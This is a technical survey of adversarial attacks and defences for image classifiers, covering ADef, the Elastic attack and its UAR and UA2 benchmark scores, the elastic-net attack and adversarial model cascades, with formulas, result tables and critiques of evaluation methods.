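ADef's success rate had been above 99% for both networks. Training on ADef examples roughly halved it but gave no protection against PGD at this limit. Training on PGD examples protected the networks against PGD and, surprisingly, protected them against ADef better than training on ADef examples did.

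Alaifari and colleagues call the result remarkable but say that it would take similar tests on ImageNet to make it more conclusive. They also conclude that training on one class of adversarial examples may not be a sufficient defence. The networks trained on ADef examples support this strongly, but those trained on PGD examples support it less well, since MNIST-A resisted both attacks.

One possible explanation is that ADef stops as soon as the label changes, so its training examples lie just beyond the decision boundary. A network can learn to classify them by moving the boundary slightly. PGD searches for the highest loss within a large permitted set, so its examples can lie much further past the boundary. The experiment did not test this explanation. A fairer comparison with PGD training would train on deformations that maximise the loss within a fixed limit on the offsets.

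The low success rates against PGD-trained networks may also be partly due to ADef's search missing deformations that would have fooled them. stAdv succeeded more often against other PGD-trained MNIST networks. The comparison is loose because stAdv had no limit on its offsets, but it suggests that ADef's 6.67% may understate the share of digits for which a harmful deformation exists.

### Distance to the boundary and fixed budgets

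PGD is a fixed-budget attack. It searches for a misclassified image within a limit the attacker chooses, and either succeeds or fails on each image. ADef is a minimum-norm attack, which searches without a limit and returns the size of the deformation field it needed, so one run gives a success rate for every limit. For example, a reader who thinks a 3-pixel limit is too large can count only the fields below 1 pixel, without running the attack again.

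A single limit can hide large differences between networks. Suppose two networks need fields of the following sizes before they misclassify three images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.4 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 3.5 pixels |
| Network B | 1.5 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 1.5 pixels |

At a limit of 1 pixel, network B withstands all three attacks and network A withstands only one. At a limit of 2 pixels, A still withstands one and B withstands none. The averages in Alaifari and colleagues' results would also not fully show this, because with a limit of 3 pixels they would leave out A's most robust image.

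Such reversals do happen with pixel changes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted the accuracy of published defences against the size of the permitted change. Seventeen defences changed rank by at least five places when they moved the comparison away from the customary L2 limit on CIFAR-10. They recommend comparing whole curves instead of single points. Alaifari and colleagues' appendix allows such a comparison because it plots the distribution of field sizes for each network.

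The size of the deformation field that a minimum-norm attack finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because the attack may have missed a smaller field that also changes the label. The reported sizes are therefore strong evidence of vulnerability, since each successful field does change the label, but much weaker evidence of robustness.

### Where the linear approximation fails

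ADef's step is accurate only if the score difference changes at a nearly constant rate over the whole step. In the example with two edge pixels, a lead of 10 logits instead of 1 would require offsets of 1.2 and 1.6 pixels. These offsets would go past the next pixel centre, where the slope can change. If the image is flat beyond the edge, the extra movement has no effect. The next iteration corrects for this by computing new slopes, but it starts from the already deformed image.

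An image with weak edges, or a network with very small gradients, causes a similar problem. The sum in the formula's denominator is then close to zero, so the predicted field becomes very large. The linear approximation is unreliable for deformations of that size.

Even when every step works, the steps together may not give the smallest field. ADef computes each step to reach the boundary from the current image, without accounting for how far that image already is from the original. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, examined this weakness in DeepFool. They shortened DeepFool's pixel changes and found that the success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, so the changes were typically larger than necessary. The shortest change must also meet the boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool's often did not.

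The remedy from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues alternates DeepFool's steps with a correction that turns the total change towards the perpendicular to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the median L2 length from 0.15 to 0.10 but took 32 gradient computations instead of 14. DeepFool had therefore overestimated the median distance by about 50%. They tested only pixel changes, but ADef takes the same kind of step and stops by the same rule, so it probably overestimates distances too, though by an unknown amount.

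They also prove that DeepFool reaches the boundary of a two-class classifier if the boundary is close enough, the gradient never becomes too small, and the gradient changes gradually. This guarantee does not carry over directly to ADef, because the slopes in bilinear sampling can change abruptly at pixel centres.

Ruoss and colleagues describe a case where a deformation attack missed a harmful field. With a limit of 0.3 pixels per direction, their attack found no such field for one MNIST digit. However, an exact calculation could not rule one out, and they conclude from this that one must exist. They do not identify the attack as ADef, but the example shows that a failed search does not prove robustness, even on a small greyscale image.

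## The Elastic attack in the ImageNet-UA benchmark

stAdv sets no fixed limit on the deformation, and ADef stops at the first misclassified image it reaches. The Elastic attack instead searches a fixed permitted set of deformations for the worst one, as PGD does for pixel changes. It belongs to *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which exists in two very different versions. Kang, Sun and colleagues published the first in 2019 and revised it in 2020. In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote it around a new benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Both versions measure how well classifiers withstand attacks that their developers did not train them against.

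### From a rough field to a smooth one

Elastic starts from a raw displacement field $W$, which gives each pixel a horizontal and a vertical offset. Each of these numbers may lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ pixels. A Gaussian filter $G$ then averages each offset with those around it, and the smoothed field $V$ deforms the image by bilinear sampling:

$$V = G * W, \qquad x'_i = x(i + V_i), \qquad \|W_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

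For images 224 pixels wide, Kang and colleagues use a filter of 25 by 25 pixels with a standard deviation of 3. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that they added the filter to make stAdv suitable for high-resolution images.

Because the limit applies to the raw field, the actual displacement depends on how similar neighbouring raw offsets are. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8 pixels. If one raw offset is 8 and all the others are zero, smoothing reduces it to about 0.14 pixels. If all the raw offsets in a 7 by 7 block are 8, the middle pixel moves about 4.6 pixels, and with a 25 by 25 block it moves the full 8. Independent random offsets between −8 and 8 mostly cancel, leaving typical displacements of about 0.4 pixels. An Elastic limit of 8 pixels is therefore not comparable with ADef's average field size of 0.6 pixels on ImageNet, which describes the finished field.

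The filter reduces tearing but does not always prevent it. After smoothing, neighbouring offsets differ by at most about $0.27\epsilon$, which happens where the raw field jumps between $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ along a straight line. This difference is about half a pixel at a limit of 2 pixels and 2.1 pixels at a limit of 8. The larger difference is enough for two neighbouring pixels to take their values in reverse order, so a small part of the image can fold over.

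The attacker optimises the raw field with PGD. Each step computes the loss gradient with respect to the smoothed offsets, passes it back through the filter, updates the raw offsets and clips them to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The filter also smooths the gradient, so each raw offset receives gradients from all the pixels it helps to move. In a flat region, stAdv's misclassification loss gives an offset no gradient, but a raw offset in Elastic can still receive one from a nearby edge that it helps to move.

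Kang and colleagues found Elastic harder to optimise than their other attacks. They used 30 steps to generate each training example, compared with 10 for the other attacks, and 200 steps for testing. They set the step size to $\epsilon/\sqrt{\text{steps}}$, which gives about 1.5 pixels for 30 steps at a limit of 8, but an example command for CIFAR-10 in their public code uses 30 steps of size 1 at that limit. They say that PGD usually gives a strong attack, but they are not confident that it comes close to the worst permitted deformation. As with any attack, accuracy under Elastic is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst permitted deformation, and this limit may be loose.

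### The UAR score

An accuracy of 50% under Elastic is hard to interpret without knowing what a good defence could achieve. Kang and colleagues compare each network with others that trained on the attack in question. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using ten types of attack at many sizes. The best accuracy that any of these networks reached against an attack $A$ of size $\epsilon$ is its adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. The score for a network $M$, called Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, is

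$$\mathrm{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's own accuracy under the attack. In OpenAI's summary of the work, a score near 100 means that a network does about as well as a defence with prior knowledge of the attack. A higher score is possible if it does better.

The six sizes differ between attacks because eight pixels of displacement can't be directly compared with eight brightness levels. Kang and colleagues repeatedly doubled each attack's limit until the networks trained on that attack fell below 25% accuracy or people could no longer recognise the images. They then kept the six sizes whose ATA values were closest to those for the L-infinity attack.

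| Elastic limit, pixels | ATA for Elastic | L-infinity limit, brightness levels | ATA for L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85.9% | 1 | 84.6% |
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 2 | 82.1% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 4 | 76.2% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 8 | 66.9% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 16 | 40.1% |
| 16 | 22.5% | 32 | 12.9% |

A developer can use these reference values to score a new defence without repeating the adversarial training. Testing one attack at one size took about an hour on a graphics processor, while training one network took at least 192 processor-hours.

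The six ATA values for Elastic add up to 402 percentage points. A network that classifies 80% of images correctly at 0.25 pixels, 70% at 0.5 pixels and none at the four larger sizes has a total of 150 points and a UAR of 37. A network with 25% accuracy at all six sizes gets the same score. UAR therefore does not show whether a network resists small deformations well or large ones slightly.

No single network is likely to score 100, because different networks usually do best against small and large deformations. During training, Kang and colleagues drew the size of each deformation at random between zero and a chosen limit. Most training deformations were therefore smaller than the limit, and the network that did best against deformations of a given size had usually been trained with a limit above that size.

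### Why small deformations can mislead

Testing only small deformations can suggest that pixel robustness carries over to deformations in general. Kang and colleagues plotted the accuracy of L2-trained networks under Elastic attacks of different sizes. L2 training appeared to help against small attacks, but the benefit disappeared against large ones.

A plausible explanation is that training against pixel changes tends to reduce the loss gradients, which by the chain rule also reduces the effect of a small displacement. A large displacement moves edges by several pixels and takes the image far outside the L2 ball used in training, where the gradient at the original image predicts the loss poorly. Networks with strong L2 training also make more mistakes on unaltered images, which puts them at a disadvantage under any attack.

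The same problem affects comparisons between pixel attacks. L-infinity training seemed to help against L2 changes on one range of sizes and hurt on another. Kang and colleagues concluded that a test should run from sizes that barely affect a trained network to sizes that defeat it or confuse people. UAR uses such a range, but it averages over sizes, so the separate accuracies are still needed to see where a defence fails.

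### Training on deformations and on pixel changes

A standard ResNet-50 with no defence has a UAR of 24.9 against Elastic, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 17% over the six sizes. AugMix, which trains on blends of several randomly altered copies of each image, raises the UAR to 38.8 and the average accuracy to 26%. It does not use an attack during training, but its random alterations include rotations and shears, which may explain part of the gain.

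Training on Elastic itself works much better. Kang and colleagues compared it with joint training, in which they attacked each image with both L-infinity and Elastic and trained the network on whichever version had the higher loss.

| Training attack and limit | UAR against L-infinity | UAR against Elastic |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, 2 pixels | 37 | 68 |
| Elastic, 4 pixels | 36 | 81 |
| Elastic, 8 pixels | 31 | 91 |
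| L-infinity, 4 levels, and Elastic, 2 pixels | 68 | 63 |
| L-infinity, 8 levels, and Elastic, 4 pixels | 35 | 65 |
| L-infinity, 16 levels, and Elastic, 8 pixels | 69 | 43 |

Stronger Elastic training raised the Elastic score from 68 to 91 but lowered the L-infinity score from 37 to 31, so resistance to deformation did not carry over to pixel changes. Alaifari and colleagues found a more extreme case on MNIST, where networks trained on ADef examples had no defence against PGD.

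Joint training was fairly successful at the smallest sizes. Compared with Elastic training at 2 pixels, it scored five points lower against Elastic and 31 points higher against L-infinity. At larger sizes, the networks could not do well against both attacks. With limits of 16 levels and 8 pixels, the Elastic score fell to 43, less than half the score from Elastic training alone.

Overfitting explains much of this failure. A network trained jointly on both attacks, with limits of 8 levels and 4 pixels, classified about 90% of its attacked training images correctly under each attack. On new images, its accuracy was 35% under L-infinity and 74% under Elastic. When Kang and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, these figures were 47% and 44%. Networks trained on only one of the attacks reached 74% on new images for L-infinity and 76% for Elastic. During joint training,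 accuracy under Elastic kept rising on the training images while falling on new ones. A larger network, ResNet-101, did slightly better but still overfitted. Because results varied so much between seeds, the odd middle row for joint training in the table may be partly due to chance.

Kang and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with common corruptions such as random blur, fog and elastic distortion. Training on small attacks usually raised accuracy on these images, but training on large Elastic attacks began to lower accuracy on images with random elastic distortion. They attribute the drop to the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, which outweighs the extra robustness when the distortion is mild.

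Kang and colleagues recommend testing with Elastic and three other attacks. They include Elastic because UAR scores against it correlated only weakly with scores against norm-limited attacks, which change pixel values. Scores against different norm-limited attacks correlated strongly with each other, so testing with a second norm added little information. Each correlation is a rough guide because it was calculated from only seven defences.

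### The 2023 benchmark and its UA2 score

In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues introduced a set of 19 attacks that are not defined by norm limits on pixel changes. They left out the plain norm-limited attacks but kept versions of Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Gabor and Snow, and added many others. They counted all 19 except Elastic as new. Eight of the attacks form the core of ImageNet-UA. Besides Elastic, these alter the JPEG encoding, overlay patterns that resemble wood grain, snow, Gabor noise or coloured polygons, shift colour channels in horizontal bars, or pixelate parts of the picture. The attacker has white-box access and tries to cause any wrong answer, while the developer may not train on the attacks used in the test.

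The summary score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is the plain average of a network's accuracies under the eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_A, f)$$

Each attack has a low, a medium and a high size, and the main results use the medium one. The Elastic attack uses sizes of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 and takes 100 steps. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the sizes as L2 limits without giving a unit. They cannot be limits on the length of the whole field in pixels. A length of 0.25 spread over an image of 224 by 224 pixels would move each pixel by only about a thousandth of a pixel, yet even random, unoptimised Elastic deformations at the benchmark's settings reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 75.2% to 62.8%.

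UA2 and UAR are not comparable. UAR combines results for one attack at six sizes, uses 100 classes with a random target class, and is divided by the accuracy of specially trained networks. UA2 combines results for eight attacks at one size each, uses all 1,000 classes, and is not normalized. A standard ResNet-50 has an Elastic UAR of 24.9 in the earlier work and an Elastic accuracy of 4.4% in the later one, but the lower number does not mean the network became less robust.

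### Pixel robustness and pretraining

The accuracies under Elastic alone are the most relevant results for deformations. The table compares them with accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | L-infinity PGD | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% |
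| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 17.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.0% | 42.5% |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% |

(Elsewhere, Kaufmann and colleagues give 8/255 as the training limit for ConvNeXt-base and 27.7% as DINOv2's accuracy under PGD. The latter is probably a copying error, as 27.7 is also its UA2 score and their later tests repeat the figure of 15.3%.)

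The four ResNet-50 networks offer the clearest comparison because they share an architecture. L-infinity training raised accuracy under Elastic from 4.4% to 11.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than 20 percentage points. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels to match, raised accuracy under Elastic to 17.9% and improved accuracy on unaltered images, but it gave almost no protection against PGD. Pixel robustness therefore helps somewhat against deformation, but a network without it can resist Elastic better.

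ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network, misclassified every image under PGD but classified 39.1% correctly under Elastic, compared with 23.8% for the L-infinity-trained ConvNeXt-base. Part of this lead comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy under Elastic (45%, compared with 31% for ConvNeXt-base).

Self-supervised pretraining is one possible reason. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 both learned from images without labels before they learned to classify. Kaufmann and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-V2 with the original ConvNeXt at three matching sizes, from 28 million to 198 million parameters. UA2 rose from 5.1% to 9.8% for the smallest pair and from 10.6% to 19.1% for the largest. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that pretraining helps, but ConvNeXt-V2 also has a new normalisation layer, which may account for some of the gain. The scores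 also cover all eight attacks, so they do not isolate the effect on deformations.

Within the ConvNeXt-V2 family, larger networks also did better against each of the eight attacks, including Elastic, although the average gain shrank as the networks grew. DINOv2 combines a large network, a different architecture and far more pretraining images, so its results do not show how much each contributes. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, trained only on the standard ImageNet-1K dataset, nearly matched DINOv2 under Elastic, which suggests that this level of accuracy does not require a vast image collection.

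A model with a higher average score (UA2) than another can be less accurate under Elastic. The L-infinity-trained ViT-base, a transformer network, has a UA2 of 25.8%, compared with 19.2% for ConvNeXt-V2-large, but is 13 percentage points less accurate under Elastic. Much of its lead in UA2 comes from the JPEG attack, under which it reached 52.6% and ConvNeXt-V2-large 0.0%.

The JPEG attack also accounts for the recommendation that developers use L2 training instead of L-infinity training as a baseline. On ResNet-50, L2 training gave a UA2 of 13.9% and L-infinity training 10.0%. Under JPEG, the accuracies were 39.7% and 6.9%, a difference that alone adds 4.1 points to the UA2 gap. The L2-trained network was slightly worse on average over the other seven attacks, and the two kinds of training were practically equal against Elastic. Elastic accuracy is therefore a better guide than UA2 to robustness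 against deformations.

### How far to trust the attack

DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy under PGD, surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training, was an artefact of the attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested the network again with one of the improved versions of PGD from AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 0.8%. Adding the other version, which targets particular wrong classes, reduced it to 0.0%.

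In the original PGD results, DINOv2's accuracy barely changed when the limit grew from 2/255 to 8/255, falling from 16.7% to 14.4%. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 with L-infinity training fell from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. This was already a sign that the attack on DINOv2 was probably not making full use of the change it was allowed, since quadrupling the limit had so little effect.

Elastic also relies on ordinary PGD, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not report an equally strong second test for it, so DINOv2's 42.6% accuracy under Elastic may be too high. The ConvNeXt-V2 results seem somewhat more reliable. PGD reduced those networks' accuracy to 0.0% under pixel changes, so its gradients were evidently useful, but it may still have missed the worst deformations.

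Most of Elastic's effect comes from optimising the deformation. In a test on 1,000 images, random deformations left ConvNeXt-V2-tiny with 75.2% accuracy, while deformations optimised for that network reduced it to 23.2%. The test also measured the effect of deformations optimised on one network and applied to another.

| Source of the deformation | ResNet-50 | ViT-small | ConvNeXt-V2-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
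| Random, no optimisation | 62.8% | 70.2% | 75.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| ViT-small | 53.1% | 8.2% | 68.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 51.0% | 60.0% | 23.2% |
| Swin-small, L-infinity training | 42.5% | 51.4% | 64.7% |

Deformations optimised on another network reduced accuracy more than random ones but far less than those optimised on the target. For an attacker without access to the target, the most effective deformations in this test came from Swin-small, another transformer network, which had L-infinity training. Deformations that fool a more robust network may exploit features that other networks also use, but the experiment can't confirm this because it varied the architecture as well as the training. ResNet-50's accuracy under its own deformations was 22.2% here and 4.4% in the main results. Sampling error with 1,000 images can't explain so large a gap, so the settings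 evidently differed. The accuracies can be compared within this test but not with those in the main table.

All these networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are not evidence of how much deformation newer general-purpose vision models can withstand.

### Whether people can still label the images

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether people still give the attacked images their original labels. The human study of stAdv had asked only which of two images looked more realistic. They showed images from 200 ImageNet classes to people on a paid labelling platform, who chose a label from several options or marked the image as too corrupted. Four people judged each image, and the majority answer counted.

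| Images | Correct label | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 91.2% | 4.5% |

Elastic reduced human accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The best network in the table above lost 43.5 points, from 86.1% to 42.6%. The two drops are not strictly comparable, since people chose from a short list and the networks from 1,000 classes, but this difference cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. The original label therefore seems to remain correct for most images at the medium Elastic setting.

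People neither gave the correct label nor judged the image corrupted for the remaining 6.0% of Elastic images, compared with 0.4% of unaltered ones. They apparently misread some deformed images without noticing anything wrong. A classifier that also gets those images wrong has not necessarily failed, so 100% accuracy is too high a target under Elastic.

How much an attack visibly distorts an image can also depend on the network it targets. Kang and colleagues found that many attacks changed an image only slightly when the network had no defence, but distorted it heavily when the network was robust. A human study that uses images made to attack an undefended network could therefore underestimate the distortion in tests of robust networks. Kang and colleagues name Elastic as a notable exception, so the human results for Elastic are more likely to hold for robust networks too.

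## The elastic-net attack and the model-cascade experiment

The elastic-net attack adds a number to each pixel value, as the gradient-sign attack and PGD do. Some papers shorten its name to "elastic", but it differs from the Elastic attack in ImageNet-UA, which bends images. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) named it in *EAD* after elastic-net regression, a statistical method that penalises coefficients with a mixture of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm.

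### The elastic-net objective

For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the attacker looks for the pixel change $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\, f(x+\delta, t) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The misclassification loss $f$ is the one in stAdv with $-\kappa$ in place of $\kappa$, so a positive $\kappa$ asks for a lead of that many logits. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the misclassification loss, and $\beta$ that of the L1 norm. If $\beta$ is zero, the objective is that of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

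The L1 term favours changes to few pixels. Changing 100 pixel values by 0.01 each and changing one value by 0.1 both give a squared L2 norm of 0.01, so the Carlini–Wagner attack penalises them equally. Their L1 norms are 1.0 and 0.1, respectively. With $\beta = 0.01$, the combined penalty is 0.02 for the spread-out change and 0.011 for the single-value change.

### How the shrinkage step sets small changes to zero

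The L1 norm has a kink at zero, and ordinary gradient descent tends to jump back and forth across it. Chen and colleagues instead use iterative shrinkage-thresholding. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the other two terms, which gives a provisional change $d_i$ for each pixel value, and then shrinks it:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} d_i - \beta & \text{if } d_i > \beta \\ 0 & \text{if } |d_i| \le \beta \\ d_i + \beta & \text{if } d_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

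With $\beta = 0.01$, provisional changes of 0.004, −0.03 and 0.2 become 0, −0.02 and 0.19. The formula gives the value of $\delta_i$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_i - d_i)^2 + \beta|\delta_i|$. For $d_i = 0.004$, moving $\delta_i$ away from zero lowers the first term at a rate of at most 0.004 and raises the second at a rate of 0.01, so zero is best. A squared penalty has no such threshold because its slope is zero at $\delta_i = 0$, so a small enough change adds almost nothing to the penalty.

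In the standard form of this algorithm, the threshold is $\beta$ multiplied by the step size. Chen and colleagues use $\beta$ alone, with an initial step size of 0.01. Their iterations therefore behave as if the L1 term had a weight of at least $100\beta$.

This affects Chen and colleagues' comparison of shrinkage with Carlini and Wagner's method of keeping pixel values in range, which writes each value as a function of an unrestricted variable. When they applied that method to the elastic-net objective, changing $\beta$ had little effect. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 changed the average L1 norm from 22.46 to 22.27, whereas with shrinkage it fell from 22.63 to 13.56. But a shrinkage threshold of 0.0001 already corresponds to an L1 weight of at least 0.01 in the objective, and at that threshold the average L1 norm was 20.98. Much of shrinkage's apparent advantage may therefore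 come from a heavier L1 penalty.

### What the elastic-net attack achieved

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet. For each image they ran up to 1,000 iterations at each of nine values of $c$ and kept the successful example with the smallest change. The table gives the average sizes of these changes for random target classes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with $\beta = 0.001$ and the smallest change chosen by L1 norm. All three attacks reached the target class every time.

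| Attack | CIFAR-10: L1 | L2 | L-infinity | ImageNet: L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| Iterated gradient-sign | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.010 |
| Elastic-net | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

Each attack has the smallest change in the norm it minimises. If every altered value changed by the same amount, the CIFAR-10 averages would correspond to the elastic-net attack altering about 98 of an image's 3,072 values and Carlini–Wagner about 1,200. The elastic-net attack's largest single change is 0.17 on average, more than five times the usual limit of 8/255. A test at that limit would exclude most of the attack's images, although their L2 norms are only slightly above the common limit of 0.5.

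The attack also defeated defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own output probabilities. Examples computed on an undefended MNIST network fooled a distilled one in up to 98.6% of cases, compared with 87.4% for Carlini–Wagner. For the hardest target classes, the rates were 87.0% and 30.5%. These rates required a large confidence margin $\kappa$; at $\kappa = 0$, few examples from any of the attacks transferred.

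The evidence that elastic-net examples improve adversarial training is weaker. Chen and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on 9,000 examples from one or both attacks, and every retrained network still failed in 100% of cases. The average L2 length of the perturbation needed for the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 1.97 before retraining to 2.47 after retraining on either kind of example and 2.51 after retraining on both.

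### The cascade defence

In *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018) tested the gradient-sign attack, virtual adversarial perturbations, "Elastic Adversarial Perturbations" and PGD. Their abstract calls the third attack "Elastic". They cite Chen and colleagues for it and describe a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties, so it is the elastic-net attack, and the experiment included no deformations.

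The defence trains a network in four stages, one per attack, in the order just given. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and trains on clean and attacked images. The current attack produces 80% of the attacked images and the earlier attacks produce the remaining 20%, so that the network stays robust to them. Only the network from the last stage classifies images, so the cascade adds no computation after training. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues found that restarting each stage from the undefended network's weights worked badly, and that reversing the order of the attacks reduced robustness.

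They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNet32 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They tested both white-box and black-box attacks. In the black-box attacks, the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs and attacks the substitute. The table lists the white-box settings, with the black-box settings in brackets where they differ.

| Setting | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
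| Gradient-sign, L-infinity limit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 (0.06) |
| PGD, L-infinity limit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.03) |
| PGD, steps | 15 (20) | 5 | 5 (40) |
| Virtual, L2 length | 5 (8) | 2 (3) | 2 |
| Virtual, power iterations | 6 (10) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Elastic-net, values of $c$ × iterations | 5 × 8 (7 × 15) | 1 × 5 (3 × 10) | 1 × 5 (9 × 1,000) |

Vijaykeerthy and colleagues chose these settings by looking at the images and at how often each attack succeeded, so their results are hard to compare with others. On CIFAR-10, the white-box gradient-sign limit is almost ten times the usual 8/255, and the white-box elastic-net attack ran for five iterations, compared with up to 9,000 in the original work.

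### Which virtual perturbation they ran

Vijaykeerthy and colleagues describe the virtual adversarial perturbation as the direction that can "most severely damage" the probability of the correct label. Miyato and colleagues used almost the same words in 2015 to describe the ordinary adversarial direction, which they contrasted with the virtual direction, which is defined without labels.

The error is probably only in the description. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues ran their attacks with CleverHans, whose virtual adversarial method follows the 2015 paper. They also list an offset $\xi$ and a number of power iterations, which the virtual method needs but the ordinary direction does not. Their results should therefore be for the virtual perturbation, although they do not say which version of CleverHans they used.

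For MNIST they set $\xi$ to an unusual value, 1 instead of one millionth. They therefore compute the gradient at a point well away from the image, where it may not approximate the product $Hd$ that power iteration requires. The MNIST attack still uses no labels, but it may not find the dominant eigenvector.

### Accuracy before and after the cascade

Vijaykeerthy and colleagues report error rates, which the tables below convert to adversarial accuracy. In the white-box setting, they trained the cascade on examples computed using the network itself.

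| White-box | Gradient-sign | Virtual | Elastic-net | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 14.6% | 30.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| MNIST, cascade | 94.9% | 96.8% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| SVHN, undefended | 24.3% | 65.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| SVHN, cascade | 97.6% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 13.8% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, cascade | 89.4% | 89.0% | 76.1% | 37.5% |

With the defence, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.1% to 98.6% on MNIST and rose slightly on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Averaged over the four attacks, the cascade was more accurate than networks trained on the matching attack alone, by about 6 percentage points on MNIST, 5 on SVHN and 3 on CIFAR-10.

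For the black-box setting, the cascade trained on examples from a substitute network, and the gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10.

| Black-box | Gradient-sign | Virtual | Elastic-net | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 16.8% | 69.1% | 91.3% | 18.1% |
| MNIST, cascade | 81.8% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 79.2% |
| SVHN, undefended | 27.3% | 68.6% | 81.2% | 28.6% |
| SVHN, cascade | 44.7% | 80.1% | 91.2% | 55.5% |
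| CIFAR-10, undefended | 33.1% | 63.6% | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, cascade | 40.8% | 69.3% | 83.9% | 58.7% |

Vijaykeerthy and colleagues conclude that training on one attack did not substantially improve robustness to the others, but their white-box results do not support this for PGD. On CIFAR-10, training on PGD alone raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.3% under the gradient-sign attack, from 5.6% to 70.7% under virtual perturbations and from 5.6% to 64.6% under the elastic-net attack. The conclusion fits elastic-net training better, which on SVHN reduced accuracy under virtual perturbations from 65.4% to 10.1%.

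The networks trained on virtual perturbations were also tested against PGD, which Miyato and colleagues did not include in their 2017 experiments. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified 87.0% of images correctly under virtual perturbations but only 7.9% under PGD. The training used correct labels on the perturbed images instead of VAT's KL penalty, so this result doesn't quite test VAT. PGD was also allowed larger perturbations, with an L2 norm of up to 5.5, compared with 2 in training.

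### Whether the virtual and gradient-sign attacks are weak

Vijaykeerthy and colleagues write that researchers generally consider the virtual and gradient-sign attacks weak because many defences withstand them. Their white-box results on undefended networks partly support this view. PGD left the lowest accuracy on all three datasets, and virtual perturbations left the highest on MNIST and SVHN. The result is clearest on MNIST, where the gradient-sign attack caused more errors with a perturbation of length at most 2.8 than the virtual attack did with one of length 5.

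The attacks ranked differently on CIFAR-10. Virtual perturbations reduced accuracy to 5.6%, as low as the elastic-net attack did, while the gradient-sign attack reduced it to 13.8%. The virtual perturbations had a length of 2, whereas a gradient-sign change of 0.3 per value can reach a length of 16.6.

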